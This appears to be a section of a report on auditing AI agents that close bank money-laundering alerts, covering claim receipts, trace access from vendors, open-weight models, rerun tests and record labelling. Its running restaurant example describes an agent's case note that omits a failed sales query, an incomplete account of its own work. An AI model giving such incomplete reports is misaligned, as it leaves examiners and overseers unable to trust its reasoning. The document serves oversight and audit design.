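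A bank can also end up with a genuine citation and a genuine log that don't belong together, for example if someone attaches the evidence for one alert to the note for another. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, address this with a "receipt" for each claim:

1. The software records exactly where the claim appears in the agent's answer.
2. It records the passage that supports the claim and the version of the document.
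3. It computes a hash, a short code that changes if the underlying data changes, from the sequence of events that led to the answer.
4. It combines these items into another hash, so replacing any of them makes the receipt invalid.

The receipts exposed 1,275 of 1,280 attempts to swap parts between records. Separate citations and logs exposed only 18% of the attempts to move a claim, and adding a shared run number raised this to 23%. Creating and checking a receipt took about two milliseconds per run. The method assumes that the software recorded events accurately.

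A valid receipt doesn't show that the passage supports the claim. Hu and colleagues' simplest test of support accepts a claim if at least half of its words appear in the source. If a document said "Restaurant sales for last year", the test would accept the claim "Deposits match restaurant sales for this year", since four of its seven words match. In a set of 20 examples, the test accepted 8 of the 11 unsupported claims. A stricter test that looked for conflicts accepted 7.3% of unsupported claims in a larger set.

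Someone still has to read the evidence, but a good display can make that easier. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) turns an agent's log into a graph that links each claim to the actions, files and checks behind it. A checker could click on the claim about the restaurant's turnover and see last year's figures. But the graph can't link a claim that the agent left out, so a rationale that never mentions the manager's note would still look well supported.

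### Running an open-weight model

A bank that runs an open-weight model itself gets the full trace. It can also keep the exact model for years and rerun old alerts on it, whereas a vendor may retire its model before an examiner reviews the alerts.

With access to the weights, a bank can also examine the computation, but it may learn less than it hopes. Li and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity associated with identifying security flaws in code. Suppressing it changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while suppressing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. In their study of the expert's false endorsement, they ran seven tests without finding a specific place in the model where the endorsement took effect. A compliance department would probably do no better with a restaurant alert.

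Models that a bank can run itself may also repeat their decisions more reliably. On 50 invented compliance alerts, Khatchadourian found that the small model Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same decision in all eight runs of every alert, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B did so on 86% of them. The Gemini and Claude models in the test, all now old, were consistent on 68% to 82% of alerts over only three runs. However, a model can be consistent without doing the task well, as Granite 3.3, another small model, gave the same decision in every run of every alert but never looked anything up.

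Besides the running costs, an open-weight model may be less capable, so the bank could end up with better records but worse decisions. If the bank kept a commercial model for the decisions and ran an open-weight model on the same alerts to supply the reasoning, the traces would be readable, but they would describe how the open-weight model reached its own answer.

### Negotiating access to full traces

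Anthropic used to offer a way to get the full trace. In October 2025, its documentation told customers who needed the full thinking of Claude 4 models "in rare cases" to contact its sales team. AWS similarly referred its customers to their account team in January 2026. Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* still included the sales contact in April 2026.

The offer may have ended since then, as the section on summaries in Anthropic's current guide no longer mentions contacting sales. A large bank may still be able to negotiate an exception. But none of the three main vendors seems to publicly offer full traces of its current models through the API, and a bank should get a written answer from its vendor before it designs an audit procedure that relies on them.

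Vendors seem to keep open the option of showing hidden reasoning later. AWS's *Reasoning capabilities* explains that Amazon's Nova 2 Lite model returns a placeholder instead of its reasoning. AWS charges for the hidden text and keeps the field in the response so that it can choose to show the text in future releases.

A bank might have more success asking the vendor to decrypt the traces of 50 sampled alerts each quarter than asking for every trace as it arrives. Fifty old money-laundering traces would be of little use for training a rival model, which should ease the vendor's main worry. The contract would need to cover models the vendor has retired and allow the bank to show the text to examiners.

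The bank would still have to trust the vendor to return the right text. It could at least compare the text's length with the token count in its log. If the restaurant trace came back with 900 tokens instead of the logged 4,000, some of the text would be missing.

### Changing one fact and running the alert again

Comparing how often the agent closes the restaurant alert with and without the manager's note tests the note's effect directly.

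Everything else has to stay the same. Khatchadourian distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent searches current systems, from a controlled replay with frozen results. In a live rerun of the restaurant alert, this year's sales figures might have arrived since the first run, and the agent would be working on a different case. A controlled replay avoids this, but the agent may ask a question it didn't ask the first time, and the bank then needs a rule for what to return.

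A handful of runs isn't enough, because an agent that gives its usual decision 90% of the time, and one other decision the rest of the time, has a 73% chance (0.9³ + 0.1³) of giving the same decision in all of three runs. Over eight runs, the chance is 43%. Anthropic's recent models also don't allow any change to the temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, so a bank that uses them has to average out the variation across runs.

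If *p*<sub>1</sub> is the closure rate with the note and *p*<sub>0</sub> the rate without it, the number of runs needed for each version is roughly:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>)²

The 7.85 comes from two common choices, a 5% risk of a false alarm if the note has no effect and an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. If the agent closes the alert in 60% of runs without the note and 70% with it, *n* is 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 350 runs for each version.

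| Closed without the note | Closed with the note | Runs for each version |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | about 80 |
| 60% | 70% | about 350 |
| 60% | 65% | about 1,470 |
| 60% | 63.7% | about 2,700 |

The last row uses the 3.7-point difference that Arcuschin and colleagues found for minority religions in loan decisions. An effect of that size could matter a lot across thousands of customers, but detecting it on a single alert would take about 5,400 runs. Even the 10-point effect would take about 700 runs, or 2.9 million output tokens at the restaurant agent's usual output length. The test is also less informative on a clear-cut alert, because an agent that closes the alert every time regardless will show no difference.

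A bank would therefore usually learn more by running several hundred different borderline alerts twice each, with and without such a note, to see whether these notes influence the agent in general. Neither version of the test can show whether a note changed one past decision. If adding the note raises the closure rate from 60% to 70%, it made the difference in at least one in seven of the closures with the note, but the counts don't show whether the restaurant's was one of them.

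The bank also has to suspect a factor before testing it. If it tests 20 harmless facts at the 5% level, it should expect about one false alarm. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* therefore recommends judging a change to an agent only against the agent's measured variation between runs, and under a rule written in advance. Before it sees any results, a bank should likewise decide which facts to test, how many runs to do and what difference would count.

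### The case against keeping full traces

A bank that can get full traces may still have good reasons not to keep all of them. Volume is the weakest reason. If an agent closes 10,000 alerts a month with 4,000 reasoning tokens each, the traces come to about 30 million words, or 200 megabytes of text, which costs almost nothing to store. Nobody could read it all, but auditors work from samples anyway.

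Customer data is a more serious concern. Torres and colleagues give every piece of evidence an access label and want the agent to retrieve only what it needs. A trace undermines these controls because it can mix the owner's name, the account history and the manager's note in one paragraph. The bank would then have to restrict the whole trace as tightly as the most sensitive item in it.

The need for confidentiality adds to this problem, because a trace may discuss whether to recommend a suspicious activity report. A search tool that lets many employees read traces could reveal more than a tool that shows only transactions.

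Traces could also hurt the bank in litigation, because they contain guesses that the model later dropped. Suppose the restaurant trace had included the line "Nine deposits just under the limit, this looks deliberate" before the model moved on to turnover. A lawyer or examiner could present that line as a finding that the bank ignored. They might even argue that the deadline for filing a report started when the model wrote it, since the deadline runs from when the bank has reason to suspect something. The bank would probably be right to reply that a guess the model dropped is not the bank's suspicion, but it would rather avoid the dispute.

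This reason is partly self-serving. If the agent suspected structuring and dropped the idea without checking, an examiner has good reason to want to know. A human investigator's rough notes create the same risk, and banks manage it with rules on what to keep and for how long.

These objections are better reasons to limit access and retention than to keep nothing. A bank could keep full traces for a random sample of closures and for disputed alerts, let only a few people read them, and delete the rest on a schedule. It should set the schedule in advance, because deleting traces after a complaint would look bad.

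### A labelled record

Whatever the bank keeps, it should label each text with who wrote it, from what, with which version, and whether anything is missing. For the restaurant, the labels might look like this:

| Text | Written by | Based on | Version | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool log | The bank's software | Six queries and their results | Software release | Nothing; it matches the ledger system's own list |
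| Vendor summary | The vendor's summarizer | The full trace | Not disclosed; date received | The trace has 4,000 tokens, the summary 800 |
| Encrypted copy | The reasoning model; the vendor encrypted it | The alert, instructions and tool results | Model version | Nothing known, but the bank can't read it |
| Case note | The reasoning model, for a reader | The same material and its own trace | Model and instruction versions | No mention of the failed sales query |

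The bank's software can fill in most of this. A reviewer would have to add the last entry, unless the bank has a program that compares notes with tool results. The date may be the only clue to which version of the summarizer wrote the summary.

The bank can also label the conclusions it draws. Li and colleagues propose a short statement for any claim based on a model's reasoning. The statement lists the links between the evidence and the claim, and marks each one as tested and supported, tested and not supported, or assumed. If a test failed to support even one link, nobody should make the claim. If no link failed but some are assumed, the claim is conditional.

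For the restaurant, the bank can state without qualification that the search for this year's sales returned no data, because the tool log shows it. A claim that the agent considered the missing figures unimportant would be conditional at best, because it assumes that the summary matches the trace and that the trace matches the computation. A claim that the manager's note had no effect would also be conditional until the bank had run the alert with and without the note.

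An empty field also needs a label giving the cause. The bank could use a short list: the bank didn't request a summary, the vendor didn't return one, the vendor withheld the text for safety reasons, the model wrote no reasoning, or the bank's own software lost the text. The list should also include "unknown", or someone who doesn't know the cause will pick the most plausible-sounding one.
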